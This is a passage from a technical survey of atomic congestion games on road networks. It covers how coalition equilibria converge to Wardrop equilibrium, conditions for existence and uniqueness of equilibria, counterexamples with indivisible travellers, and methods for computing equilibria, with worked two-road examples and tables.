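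The two-road example shows how quickly the effect of coalitions disappears. Divide a traffic of 1 among $K$ equal coalitions. Wan proves that on parallel roads coalitions of the same size send the same traffic on every road, so if the total on road 1 is $x$, each coalition contributes $x/K$. Equal marginal costs require

$$x + 10 + \frac{x}{K} \;=\; 10(1-x) + 1 + \frac{10(1-x)}{K},$$

and hence

$$x = \frac{K+10}{11(K+1)}.$$

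This exceeds the Wardrop share of 1/11 by $9/(11(K+1))$, so doubling the number of coalitions roughly halves the gap. The table's last column gives the saving over the Wardrop equilibrium as a percentage of the greatest possible saving. A single coalition achieves this greatest saving, which is 1.84 per unit of traffic.

| Coalitions $K$ | Traffic on road 1 | Cost on road 1 | Cost on road 2 | Average cost | Saving kept |
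|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10.50 | 6.00 | 8.25 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.364 | 10.36 | 7.36 | 8.45 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.227 | 10.23 | 8.73 | 9.07 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.165 | 10.17 | 9.35 | 9.48 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.099 | 10.10 | 10.01 | 10.02 | 4% |
| Limit | 0.091 | 10.09 | 10.09 | 10.09 | 0% |

With $K$ equal coalitions, $4K/(K+1)^2$ of the saving remains. Two coalitions lose little of it, because each still has half the traffic and takes into account a large part of the delay it causes. Ten coalitions lose two thirds of it, but the average cost does not come within 1 per cent of the Wardrop value until there are 71. A planner who used Wardrop's model for a road shared by ten equal fleets would overestimate the average cost by about 6 per cent.

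In this table the cost rises towards the Wardrop value, consistent with a theorem of Cominetti and colleagues on identical players. The limit theorem does not establish whether the cost approaches that value from below or above.

### When some coalitions stay large

A city may have one or two big fleets among many small ones. Wan extends the theorem to this case for parallel roads. She fixes the sizes of some coalitions and lets the others, which may differ in size, shrink so that the size of the largest tends to zero. She also allows for individuals. In the limit, the traffic is a composite equilibrium in which the fixed coalitions face a mass of individuals. The average cost of each fixed coalition converges to its cost in that equilibrium, and that of each vanishing coalition to the cost of an individual.

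Her proof follows the same steps as the one above, but the marginal-cost terms of the large coalitions stay in the inequality and only those of the vanishing coalitions move to the error. If $\delta_n$ is the size of the largest vanishing coalition in the $n$th game, $R$ the number of roads and $M$ a bound on the slopes of their costs, the flow satisfies the composite inequality with an error of at most

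$$\epsilon_n = 2\,\delta_n M R.$$

An intermediate line of the printed proof lacks absolute values and would make the error zero, but the bound holds once they are restored. The error measures how much rearranging the traffic could appear to save if costs, or marginal costs for the large coalitions, stayed at their present values. For 100 equal coalitions on the two roads, with no large ones, the bound is 0.4, while the actual error is 0.009, the apparent saving from moving everybody to road 2.

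Suppose one coalition keeps half the travellers and the other half forms one or more coalitions of equal size. If the other half forms one coalition, 4/11 of all traffic takes road 1, as in the previous section. If it forms two coalitions of 1/4, the large coalition sends 0.25 by road 1 and each small one sends about 0.023, for a total of about 0.295. If it forms three coalitions of 1/6, each is below the threshold of 1/5 for using road 1, so only the large coalition uses that road. It sends 3/11, or about 0.273, the same amount as if the other half were individuals.

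In this case the game reaches its limit with three small coalitions. Splitting them further leaves the average cost at 8.82, well below the Wardrop value of 10.09. So when one fleet is large, treating all other travellers as individuals can be quite accurate even if they belong to fair-sized fleets, but treating the large fleet's vehicles as individuals would be a serious mistake.

### Bounds on the distance

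A small error in the inequality does not by itself show that the traffic is close to the Wardrop pattern. If costs hardly rise with traffic, very different flows can come close to satisfying it. Jacquot and Wan therefore assume that every road's cost has a slope of at least some $c_0 > 0$. Let $x$ be the equilibrium of the small players and $w$ the Wardrop flow. Put $y = w$ in the approximate inequality for $x$, put $y = x$ in the exact inequality for $w$, and add the two. If the error is at most $\epsilon$, this gives

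$$c_0 \sum_a (x_a - w_a)^2 \;\le\; \sum_a \bigl(c_a(x_a) - c_a(w_a)\bigr)(x_a - w_a) \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The square of the distance between the flows is therefore at most $\epsilon/c_0$. Jacquot and Wan's own theorem covers parallel roads and players with different available choices, so their bound has a second term for the mismatch between the finite game and its limit. Their purpose is partly computational, because a Wardrop equilibrium among a continuum of differing individuals is hard to find directly, but a game with finitely many players can approximate it to any required accuracy.

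On the two roads with $K$ equal coalitions there is no mismatch, and their bound on the squared distance is $80/K$. The squared distance between two ways of dividing one unit of traffic between two roads is at most 2, so the bound excludes nothing until there are more than 40 coalitions. With 100 coalitions it allows a distance of up to 0.89, while the actual distance is about 0.011.

Most of this gap comes from the square root. Equal coalitions allow a sharper estimate, because each contributes $x_a/K$ to road $a$ and the error term, tested at $y = w$, becomes

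$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_a x_a\, c_a'(x_a)(w_a - x_a).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most a constant times the distance between $x$ and $w$, divided by $K$. Dividing both sides by the distance leaves a bound proportional to $1/K$ instead of $1/\sqrt{K}$. On the two roads the bound is $10/K$, or 0.1 for 100 coalitions. This is still larger than the exact distance, but it shrinks at the same rate as $K$ grows.

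Paccagnan, Gentile and colleagues (2017), in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints*, prove a bound of order $1/\sqrt{K}$ on this distance for a wider class of games, in which a player's cost depends on its own choice and the average choice of all players. Their bound allows new players to differ from the existing ones, while the only earlier bound they knew of was for congestion games that grow by adding exact copies of the players.

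They also show that, under mild conditions, a player who leaves a Wardrop equilibrium can gain at most a constant divided by the number of players. On the two roads, suppose that each of $K$ equal coalitions sends 1/11 of its members by road 1, so that the traffic is in Wardrop equilibrium. A coalition that alone changed its split could lower its average cost by $81/(44K)$. With ten coalitions this is 0.18, and with a hundred it is 0.018, on a journey that costs 10.09. A small coalition might not think such a gain worth coordinating for.

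The limit takes a different form for indivisible players, because their equilibria may involve choosing routes at random. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, as the players' weights tend to zero, the random traffic in every Nash equilibrium converges in distribution to the set of Wardrop equilibria. It also treats players who keep a weight of one but each travel with a probability that tends to zero. Traffic then stays random even in the limit, where the number of travellers on each road follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of many rare independent events. The mean numbers on the roads form a Wardrop equilibrium for suitably adjusted costs.

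## When an equilibrium exists and when it is the only one

Haurie and Marcotte's limit theorem describes what happens to equilibria as coalitions shrink, but it assumes that equilibria exist. They nearly always do if traffic can be divided freely. Whether there is only one equilibrium is harder to settle, and depends on how steeply costs rise with traffic, how much the coalitions differ in size and how the roads connect. If travellers are indivisible, there may no longer be an equilibrium once some of them form a coalition.

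### Existence when traffic is divisible

J. B. Rosen proved in 1965 that a game has a Nash equilibrium if each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set, and each player's cost is continuous in all players' choices and convex in the player's own choice. Game theorists call these concave games because Rosen wrote about payoffs to be maximised. In *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks* (1993), Orda, Rom and Shimkin applied the theorem to users who send data over shared links, which is mathematically the same problem as that of coalitions on roads.

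A Nash equilibrium is a flow in which every coalition's routes are a best reply to the others' traffic. The proof that one exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Convex costs make each coalition's set of best replies convex, and continuous costs ensure that a limit of best replies is again a best reply. The sets of feasible flows are also closed and convex, as the theorem requires, and they are bounded once loops are excluded. Richman and Shimkin point out that no best reply includes a loop, because a loop only adds to the cost.

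The most important assumption is convexity. A coalition's cost on road $a$ is $x_a^k c_a(x_a)$, and the second derivative of this in its own traffic is $2c_a' + x_a^k c_a''$. This is nonnegative if the road's cost is increasing and convex, and also for some concave costs, such as $\sqrt{x}$. Rosen's theorem requires that $c_a$ never falls and that $x\,c_a(x)$ is convex. The individual travellers are represented by a fictitious player who minimises Beckmann's sum of integrals. This player's cost is convex as long as road costs never fall, so composite equilibria exist under the same conditions.

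The variational inequality gives a second proof of existence. The proof uses a map that takes a feasible flow, subtracts its marginal costs, and returns the feasible flow nearest to the result. If marginal costs are continuous, this is a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives a flow that the map leaves unchanged. Such a flow satisfies the inequality. This argument needs the slopes $c_a'$ to be continuous, whereas Rosen's allows kinks in $c_a$. It also needs convexity, as before, to ensure that a solution of the inequality is an equilibrium. When all travellers choose individually, continuous road costs are enough, even if the cost of one road depends on the traffic on other roads.

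Some costs rise to infinity as a road fills up, such as the standard queueing delay $1/(C-x)$, where $C$ is the road's capacity and $x$ is its traffic. Gridlock could then count as an equilibrium if no coalition could escape an infinite cost by rerouting only its own travellers. Orda and colleagues exclude this by assumption. Richman and Shimkin note that, for traffic between two points, gridlock is ruled out if every set of roads separating the origin from the destination has more combined capacity than the total traffic.

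### Rosen's condition for uniqueness

A planner who computes one equilibrium wants to know that traffic will reach that one. Shimkin adds that uniqueness is useful because there are almost no efficient methods for finding all the equilibria when there are several, and because tolls are much easier to design around a single equilibrium.

Each coalition has only one best reply if its cost is strictly convex, but several flows may still be made up of mutual best replies. Rosen's condition excludes this. It requires positive weights $\rho_k$, one for each player, such that

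$$\sum_a \sum_k \rho_k \bigl(\hat c_a^{\,k}(x) - \hat c_a^{\,k}(y)\bigr)(x_a^k - y_a^k) \;>\; 0$$

for any two different feasible flows $x$ and $y$, where $\hat c_a^{\,k}$ is the marginal cost to coalition $k$. Rosen called this diagonal strict convexity. For a function $g$ of one variable, the corresponding condition $(g(x)-g(y))(x-y) > 0$ means that $g$ is strictly increasing. Rosen's condition is thus a form of strict monotonicity for all the marginal costs together.

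To see why it implies uniqueness, suppose that $x$ and $y$ are both equilibria. At $x$, coalition $k$ cannot gain by moving towards $y^k$, so $\sum_a \hat c_a^{\,k}(x)(y_a^k - x_a^k) \ge 0$. At $y$ it cannot gain by moving towards $x^k$, which gives the same inequality with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. Adding the two gives

$$\sum_a \bigl(\hat c_a^{\,k}(x) - \hat c_a^{\,k}(y)\bigr)(x_a^k - y_a^k) \;\le\; 0$$

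for each coalition. Multiplying by the weights and summing over coalitions contradicts Rosen's condition. The weights can be chosen freely because each coalition satisfies its own inequality.

It is sufficient to check the condition one road at a time, with the same weights throughout. For an affine cost $\alpha x + \beta$ this takes one line. The marginal cost to coalition $k$ is $\alpha x_a + \beta + \alpha x_a^k$. Write $\Delta^k$ for the difference between the coalition's traffic on the road in the two flows, and $\Delta$ for the difference in total traffic. With all weights equal to 1, the road contributes

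$$\sum_k \alpha(\Delta + \Delta^k)\,\Delta^k \;=\; \alpha\Bigl(\Delta^2 + \sum_k (\Delta^k)^2\Bigr),$$

which is positive unless every $\Delta^k$ is zero. So if $\alpha$ is positive on every road, there is only one equilibrium, whatever the network and however many coalitions there are. On the two roads of the running example, the equilibrium found earlier for two coalitions of 1/2 is therefore the only one.

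Individuals' marginal cost has no extra term, so when they are present the road contributes $\alpha\bigl(\Delta^2 + \sum (\Delta^k)^2\bigr)$, where the sum runs over the coalitions only. This is zero only if the total traffic and each coalition's traffic are the same in both flows. The individuals' combined traffic on each road is then also the same, although any two individuals may swap roads. Therefore, even a coalition too small to change the traffic on the two roads can split between them in only one way at equilibrium.

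### How steep the costs may be

Altman, Başar and colleagues (2002), in *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, carried out the same check for costs of the form $\alpha x^p + \beta$, which the US Bureau of Public Roads introduced for road traffic. The exponent may differ from road to road. With $N$ coalitions and equal weights, the condition holds on any network if every exponent is positive and below

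$$\frac{3N+1}{N-1}.$$

(The printed theorem has $3N-1$ in the numerator, but the last line of its proof gives $3N+1$.) This limit is 7 for two coalitions, 5 for three and 4 for five, and it falls towards 3 as the number grows. Exponents up to 3 therefore satisfy the condition for any number of coalitions. So do polynomials of degree at most three with nonnegative coefficients, because each term satisfies the condition separately and the contributions add up. Planners commonly use an exponent of 4 in the Bureau's formula, and the theorem covers that exponent only for up to four coalitions.

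Rosen's condition can fail when a road's cost rises steeply. Suppose one coalition has all the traffic on a road with cost $x^8$, and it withdraws one small unit while a newcomer adds two, so the total rises by one. Measured in multiples of the road's slope, the large coalition's marginal cost falls by 1 because it has less traffic of its own there, but rises by 8 because the total has grown and the road has become steeper. The net rise of 7, multiplied by the coalition's change of −1, gives −7. The newcomer's marginal cost rises by 3, and multiplying by its change of 2 gives 6. The sum is −1, so the condition fails. Giving the newcomer more weight could make this sum positive, but would make it more negative when the two exchange roles.

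Orda and colleagues found a similar limit for the queueing delay $1/(C-x)$. With two coalitions, setting each coalition's weight equal to the other's traffic satisfies the condition if every road's capacity exceeds the total traffic. If the total traffic could fill some road to capacity, no choice of weights satisfies it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so equilibria can still be unique when it fails, and other proofs show this for particular groups of coalitions or particular networks.

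### Equal coalitions and parallel roads

If all coalitions have the same size, origin and destination, any network has only one equilibrium, as long as costs are increasing and convex. Orda and colleagues first prove that equal coalitions divide their traffic in the same way. Suppose instead that coalition $i$ has more traffic than coalition $j$ on some road. The difference between $i$'s flow and $j$'s, found by subtracting $j$'s from $i$'s, has no net inflow or outflow at any point, so it contains a closed loop. On this loop, $i$ has more traffic than $j$ on every road that runs forwards, and $j$ has more on every road that runs backwards.

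For each point $v$, let $\lambda_v^i$ be the lowest marginal cost to $i$ of getting from $v$ to the destination. On a forward road from $u$ to $v$,

$$\lambda_u^i - \lambda_v^i \;=\; \hat c_a^{\,i} \;>\; \hat c_a^{\,j} \;\ge\; \lambda_u^j - \lambda_v^j.$$

The equality holds because $i$ uses the road, and the strict inequality holds because $i$ has more traffic of its own there. So $\lambda^i - \lambda^j$ falls along the road, and by the same reasoning along the backward roads too. But it cannot fall at every step of a closed loop, because it must return to its starting value.

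Each of $K$ equal coalitions must therefore have $x_a/K$ on road $a$, and its marginal cost is $c_a(x_a) + x_a c_a'(x_a)/K$, which depends only on the total traffic $x_a$. The equilibrium is the same as if individuals faced these higher costs, so Beckmann's minimisation gives a single answer.

On parallel roads, the coalitions may differ in size. They may even have different cost functions for the same road, if each coalition's marginal cost rises with both the total traffic and its own traffic. Let a coalition's level be its marginal cost on the roads it uses.

 

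Suppose there were two equilibria, $x$ and $y$, and some roads were busier in $y$. A coalition whose level is no higher in $y$ must have less traffic in $y$ on each busier road, or none there in either equilibrium, since otherwise its marginal cost there would exceed its level. A coalition whose level is higher in $y$ has at least as much traffic in $y$ as in $x$ on every road that is not busier. Its total is fixed, so it has no more traffic in $y$ on the busier roads taken together. The busier roads together therefore carry no more traffic in $y$ than in $x$, which is a contradiction. The total on each road must be the same in both equilibria, and with these totals fixed, each coalition's size determines its split.

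### Networks that guarantee a single equilibrium

Uniqueness also extends to some networks beyond parallel roads. Milchtaich (2005), in *Topological Conditions for Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Networks*, studied individuals whose costs differ under the same congestion, and identified the networks between two points on which their equilibrium costs are always unique. Richman and Shimkin proved that coalitions have a unique equilibrium for every choice of costs on exactly the same networks, which both papers call nearly parallel.

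Such a network has two junctions joined by any number of separate roads or chains of roads, with the origin and destination at any two points in it. Several of these networks can also be connected end to end. If the origin and destination are the two junctions, the network is a set of parallel roads. If they lie in the middle of two different chains, there are two routes from origin to destination, with one or more links connecting the two routes.

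The smallest networks outside the class have five roads. In one, two roads lead from the origin to a junction, two lead from there to the destination, and the fifth bypasses the junction. Richman and Shimkin constructed two equilibria on this network for three coalitions with two routes each.

The uniqueness result also extends to networks with individuals. On a nearly parallel network, the total traffic on each road, each coalition's traffic and the individuals' travel costs are unique.

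In Richman and Shimkin's examples with several equilibria, different coalitions have different cost functions for the same road. Cominetti and colleagues asked whether there could also be several equilibria when everybody has the same cost function for each road, as in most traffic models. Bhaskar, Fleischer and colleagues answered yes in 2009, in *Equilibria of Atomic Flow Games are not Unique*.

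Their analysis starts by subtracting one supposed equilibrium, $f$, from another, $g$. Each coalition sends the same amount of traffic in both, so its change of flow is a circulation, meaning that as much enters every point as leaves it. An agreeing cycle for a coalition is a closed loop where the coalition's change runs in one direction all the way around and the total change on each road is zero or in that same direction.

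Two equilibria cannot have an agreeing cycle. On such a loop, let $P$ be the sum of the coalition's marginal costs on the roads from which it withdraws traffic, and $Q$ the sum on the roads to which it adds traffic. In $f$ the coalition is using the roads it later withdraws from, so $P(f) \le Q(f)$. In $g$ it is using the others, so $Q(g) \le P(g)$. But where the coalition adds traffic the total does not fall, so $Q(g) > Q(f)$, and where it withdraws traffic the total does not rise, so $P(g) < P(f)$. Together these give

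$$P(g) < P(f) \le Q(f) < Q(g) \le P(g),$$

which is impossible. Uniqueness therefore holds on any network where every possible set of circulations has an agreeing cycle, a question about the layout of the roads alone.

With two coalitions, whether the equilibrium is unique depends on whether the network can be reduced to four points with a road between every pair by deleting roads or shrinking them to points. If it cannot, the equilibrium is unique for all increasing, convex costs, even if the coalitions have different origins and destinations. If it can, some costs give two equilibria.

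With more than two coalitions but only two sizes, and a common origin and destination, the equilibrium is unique if the network is series-parallel. Such a network is built only by joining pieces end to end or side by side. On it, coalitions of the same size put equal amounts of traffic on each road, so they can be treated as a bundle. That leaves two circulations, and the argument for two coalitions applies. On other networks, a larger coalition can send less traffic along a road than a smaller one, as Orda and colleagues show in a four-point example with coalitions of 7 and 4.

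A network of two routes with a link between them is nearly parallel, so its equilibrium is unique for coalitions of any sizes, but it is not series-parallel. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore go too far when they state in their introduction that only series-parallel networks guarantee uniqueness for coalitions of two sizes.

With three or more sizes, the guarantee covers only nearly parallel pieces, which may now branch like a tree. The five-road network above is series-parallel but not nearly parallel. It always has a unique equilibrium with two sizes of coalition, but may not with three. The counterexample has 200 coalitions of three sizes and puts about 414 million units of traffic on the bypass. Bhaskar and colleagues call the values on this road "quite unappealing".

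### Two equilibria on six roads

Their example with two coalitions is easier to follow. Roads lead from the origin $O$ to junctions $P$ and $Q$, and from each junction to the destination $D$. A link also runs from $P$ to $Q$, and a direct road runs from $O$ to $D$. The larger coalition has about 1,425.4 units of traffic and the smaller one about 285.4. The costs are as follows.

| Road | Cost at lower traffic | Cost at higher traffic | Traffic where the slope changes |
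|---|---|---|---|
| $OP$ and $QD$ | $0.1694x + 293.11$ | $0.55x + 65$ | about 599.3 |
| $PD$ and $OQ$ | $0.02x + 670$ | the same | – |
| $PQ$ | $0.06x + 208$ | the same | – |
| $OD$ | $0.5699x + 585.81$ | $x + 323.74$ | about 609.3 |

Bhaskar and colleagues give two equilibria. The average costs in the last row follow from their figures.

| | Larger, first | Larger, second | Smaller, first | Smaller, second |
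|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic on $O$–$P$–$D$ | 500 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic on $O$–$Q$–$D$ | 500 | 504 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic on $O$–$P$–$Q$–$D$ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Traffic on $O$–$D$ | 425.4 | 417.4 | 185.4 | 190.4 |
| Marginal cost of routes used | 1,360 | 1,170 | 1,120 | 1,041 |
| Average cost | 1,033.1 | 1,032.9 | 958.9 | 955.7 |

Roads $OP$ and $QD$ each carry 600 units in the first equilibrium, just above the kink where the slope of their cost function changes, and 599 in the second, just below it. The cost of using these roads is almost the same in both equilibria, but the delay added by one more vehicle is more than two thirds lower in the second. For the larger coalition, with about 500 units on each of these roads, the extra term in the marginal cost falls from 275 to 85. The flow on the direct road also crosses a kink, so each coalition's marginal cost falls by the same amount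 on all the routes it uses, and neither has a reason to move back.

There is no agreeing cycle. From one equilibrium to the other, the larger coalition moves 8 units from the direct road to the routes through $P$ and $Q$, while the smaller coalition moves 5 units the other way. On $OP$ and $QD$ the larger coalition adds traffic, but the total falls because the smaller one removes more than the larger one adds. The total also falls on the direct road, although the smaller coalition adds traffic there.

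Both coalitions have a lower average cost in the second equilibrium, by only about 0.01 per cent for the larger and 0.3 per cent for the smaller, but neither can bring it about alone. The example would also work without kinks, using a smooth convex cost with the same values and slopes at the two equilibria. But the slope must change sharply within a unit or two of the traffic that the roads happen to carry. Multiple equilibria therefore seem rare on real roads, though the example sets no limit on how far apart they could be on another network.

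Individuals on the same six roads would have only one possible set of travel costs, since each road has the same cost in every Wardrop equilibrium. The proof adds two inequalities, as Rosen's argument does, but uses costs in place of marginal costs. If $x$ and $y$ are the flows in two equilibria, the sum of $(c_a(x_a) - c_a(y_a))(x_a - y_a)$ over all roads cannot be positive, and no term can be negative, so every term is zero. The argument fails for coalitions because two of them can have different marginal costs on the same road, and it fails for Milchtaich's individuals because they have different costs on the same road. Differences between players threaten uniqueness, but their size does not, so equal coalitions with common endpoints are as predictable as individuals.

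### Coalitions of indivisible travellers

Rosen's theorem requires each player to be able to choose any mixture of two feasible plans. A lorry cannot take half of each of two routes, so the theorem does not apply to indivisible players. If they all have the same size and act separately, there is nonetheless always a pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody chooses a route at random. Rosenthal proved this in 1973 with a discrete version of Beckmann's sum,

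$$\Phi = \sum_a \bigl(c_a(1) + c_a(2) + \dots + c_a(x_a)\bigr),$$

where $x_a$ is now the number of players on road $a$. When one player switches from road $a$ to road $b$, the sum loses $c_a(x_a)$ and gains $c_b(x_b+1)$, which is exactly the change in her own cost. There are finitely many ways to assign players to routes, so one of them has the smallest sum, and from there nobody can gain by switching.

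If some of these players form a coalition that assigns routes to its members to minimise their total cost, the game may have no equilibrium. *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) shows this with only four travellers and two identical roads. The cost to each traveller on a road is 0 with one user, 12 with two, 16 with three and 18 with four. If everyone acts separately, there is an equilibrium with two travellers on each road, since each has a cost of 12 and switching would raise it to 16.

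Suppose three of the four travellers form a coalition. Putting all three on one road costs the coalition at least 48, so it always puts two on one road and one on another. The table gives the coalition's total cost, followed by the remaining traveller's cost.

| Coalition's choice | Other traveller on road A | Other traveller on road B |
|---|---|---|
| Two members on A, one on B | 32, 16 | 36, 12 |
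| One member on A, two on B | 36, 12 | 32, 16 |

The coalition does better when the other traveller shares a road with two of its members, because its third member then has a road to herself. The other traveller does better sharing a road with only one member. Whatever the assignment, either the other traveller or the coalition wants to change it, so there is no pure equilibrium.

There is an equilibrium in which the coalition and the other traveller each choose between their two options at random, with equal probability. The coalition's expected cost is 34, down from 36 when its members acted separately, and the other traveller's is 14, up from 12. The total for all four travellers is still 48.

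Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky prove that a pure equilibrium always exists on parallel roads if no coalition has more than two members, so no smaller example is possible there, since a counterexample needs a coalition of at least three and somebody outside it. They start from an equilibrium in which everyone chooses alone, then swap travellers between roads until the two members of each pair are on different roads. The swaps leave the number on each road unchanged, and a pair on different roads cannot gain by moving. The proof needs a further adjustment when one road is so crowded that both members of some pairs have to use it.

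With pairs, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed only when each traveller uses a single road. In a second example, three travellers each need two out of three identical facilities, and the cost per user of a facility is 0, 3 or 4 for one, two or three users. If two of the travellers form a pair, there is no pure equilibrium. The single traveller wants all three facilities to have two users each, which costs her 6 and the pair 12. The pair can reduce its cost to 11 by changing one member's choice, which raises the single traveller's cost to 7.

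### Conditions that restore an equilibrium

In the example with four travellers, the second user of a road adds 12 to its cost, the third only 4 and the fourth only 2. Because these increases shrink, the coalition gains by putting two of its members on the same road as the other traveller. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky credit Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler with a proof that on parallel roads a pure equilibrium exists for coalitions of any size if costs are convex, meaning that each further user adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. If the costs with one, two, three and four users were instead 0, 12, 24 and 36, the coalition's total cost would be 36 with two travellers on each road. Moving a member to leave another alone would raise that total to 48, so the even division would be an equilibrium.

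On general networks, an equilibrium exists if costs are affine. Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2008), in *Atomic congestion games among coalitions*, proved that there is then a function that changes by exactly as much as a coalition's cost when that coalition reroutes its members, as Rosenthal's function does for single players. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky show that on parallel roads with at least one pair and at least one single traveller, such a function exists only if costs are affine.

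The proof uses a sequence of moves that ends where it began. Suppose that a pair and a single traveller all start on road A, which costs $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$ for one, two or three users. One member of the pair moves to road B, then the single traveller does too, and then each returns in the same order. Since everybody is back at the start, the changes in the movers' costs must add up to zero if a potential function exists. The sum is $2a_2 - a_1 - a_3$, which is zero only if the cost rises by the same amount with each additional user. With other costs, an equilibrium may still exist, but proving that requires a different argument.

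Even without coalitions, a pure equilibrium may not exist when players have unequal weights and cannot split their traffic, as when a haulier must keep a large shipment together. Orda and colleagues foresaw that limiting each user to a single path could lead to endless oscillation, and Milchtaich credits Libman and Orda with the first two-player example, in 2001. *Equilibria in Multiclass and Multidimensional Atomic Congestion Games* proves that when there are several classes of such players and costs depend on the traffic of each class, only certain affine and certain exponential cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium.

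Existence also depends on whether a coalition may make some of its members worse off. Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020), in *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, consider identical roads with increasing costs, where each traveller may have access to only some of the roads. A coalition moves only if no member loses and at least one gains. Under this rule, for any given grouping of the travellers into coalitions, there is always an assignment from which no single traveller, none of the coalitions and not all the travellers together would move. In the four-traveller example, the even division is such an assignment. The coalition's move away from it would lower one member's cost by 12 but raise the cost of each of the other two by 4, and they would refuse unless she compensated them.

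## Computing an equilibrium

On two parallel roads, a planner can find an equilibrium by hand by setting marginal costs equal. This is harder in a city with thousands of roads, because she does not know in advance which of them each coalition will use. In the easiest cases she can minimise a single function, as in Beckmann's programme for individual travellers. Otherwise she usually has to adjust the coalitions' routes step by step, and the adjustments do not always converge.

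### When one minimisation is enough

To do for coalitions what Beckmann's sum does for individuals, a function must have the marginal cost $\hat c_a^{\,k}$ as its derivative with respect to $x_a^k$, for every coalition and every road. Game theorists call it a potential function. A smooth function has the same mixed second derivative in whichever order one differentiates, so coalition $k$'s marginal cost would have to respond to $j$'s traffic exactly as $j$'s responds to $k$'s. The two responses are

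$$\frac{\partial \hat c_a^{\,k}}{\partial x_a^j} = c_a' + x_a^k c_a'' \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial \hat c_a^{\,j}}{\partial x_a^k} = c_a' + x_a^j c_a''.$$

They agree if the road's cost function is a straight line, so that $c_a'' = 0$, or if the two coalitions have equal traffic on the road. Cominetti and colleagues give a convex programme for each of these cases.

With affine costs $c_a(x) = q_a x + r_a$, the function is

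$$P(x) = \sum_a \Bigl[\tfrac{q_a}{2}\Bigl(x_a^2 + \sum_k (x_a^k)^2\Bigr) + r_a x_a\Bigr].$$

The derivative of $P$ with respect to $x_a^k$ is $q_a x_a + r_a + q_a x_a^k$, the marginal cost to coalition $k$. Since $P$ is convex, a feasible flow is an equilibrium exactly when it minimises $P$. The coalitions may differ in size and have different origins and destinations. Any individuals' traffic counts towards $x_a$ but adds no squared terms of its own, so $P$ is Beckmann's sum when there are only individuals.

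Standard methods of convex programming minimise $P$ to any fixed accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the input. With rational affine costs, there is an equilibrium with rational flows, because once one knows which roads each coalition uses, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations with rational coefficients. Cominetti and colleagues thought that one could only approximate an equilibrium, because it may involve irrational numbers, but that difficulty does not arise with these costs. Huang found a method that computes such an equilibrium exactly for coalitions with a common origin and destination, on networks where the socially optimal traffic on each road never falls as the total grows, including all series-parallel networks.

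For $K$ equal coalitions with common endpoints, costs need not be affine. The programme of Cominetti and colleagues finds the total traffic on each road by solving

$$\min_x \; \sum_a \Bigl[x_a c_a(x_a) + (K-1)\int_0^{x_a} c_a(z)\,dz\Bigr] \quad \text{over all feasible flows } x,$$

and each coalition then takes a share of $1/K$ on every road. The derivative of the bracket is $K$ times $c_a(x_a) + (x_a/K)\,c_a'(x_a)$, which is the marginal cost to a coalition with that share. The programme adds the social cost to $K-1$ times Beckmann's sum. With one coalition only the social cost remains, while with a great many the Beckmann term dominates, in keeping with Haurie and Marcotte's limit theorem. In the two-road example, where the costs are $x+10$ and $10x+1$, its solution is the share on road 1 found earlier, $(K+10)/(11(K+1))$.

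The same programme gives the total traffic on each road for unequal coalitions if, at equilibrium, every coalition uses every road that any of them uses. In that case, adding up the coalitions' equilibrium conditions on each road gives the condition for a minimum of the programme. On the two roads, coalitions of 0.6 and 0.4 send 3/11 and 1/11 of all traffic by road 1. Their total of 4/11 is the same as for two coalitions of 1/2, although the larger coalition sends 45 per cent of its members by that road and the smaller one only 23 per cent. A planner could therefore predict the total on each road without knowing the two sizes, provided that the smaller coalition has more than 0.3 of the travellers. Below that size it stops using road 1, and the coalitions' conditions no longer add up to the condition for a minimum.

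### Replying in turn and replying at once

When there is no single function to minimise, the most natural method is to imitate the coalitions by computing their best replies repeatedly, starting from any feasible flow, until nobody changes routes. Each best reply is an ordinary convex minimisation with everyone else's traffic held fixed. Numerical analysts call this method relaxation or diagonalisation. The coalitions can reply in turn, each to the latest traffic, or all at once, each to the traffic of the previous round.

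The order matters even on two roads. If $K$ equal coalitions share them and the others together send $Y_{-k}$ by road 1, then coalition $k$'s best reply is to send

$$y_k = \frac{1 + 10/K}{22} - \frac{Y_{-k}}{2},$$

unless this is negative or exceeds the coalition's size, in which case it sends nothing or everyone. With two coalitions that start at zero and reply at once, each sends 0.273, then 0.136, then 0.205, then 0.170, and so on towards the equilibrium value of 2/11, or 0.182. With three, the total on road 1 behaves quite differently.

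| Round | Three coalitions reply at once | Three coalitions reply in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.591 | 0.345 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.297 |
| Equilibrium | 0.295 | 0.295 |

A coalition offsets half of any excess that the others send along road 1. If each of $K$ coalitions sends $\varepsilon$ more than at equilibrium, each one faces an excess of $(K-1)\varepsilon$ from the others and cuts its own traffic to $(K-1)\varepsilon/2$ below the equilibrium value. With two coalitions the error halves in every round. With three it changes sign but not size, so the traffic swings back and forth for ever. With four or more the swings grow until, in some rounds, no coalition uses road 1. Ten coalitions that start at zero alternate between leaving road 1 empty and sending 10/11 of all traffic along it, and with twelve or more all the traffic swings from one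 road to the other. The coalitions overshoot because they all correct the same error at once, each with a reply that would be right if the others kept their traffic unchanged.

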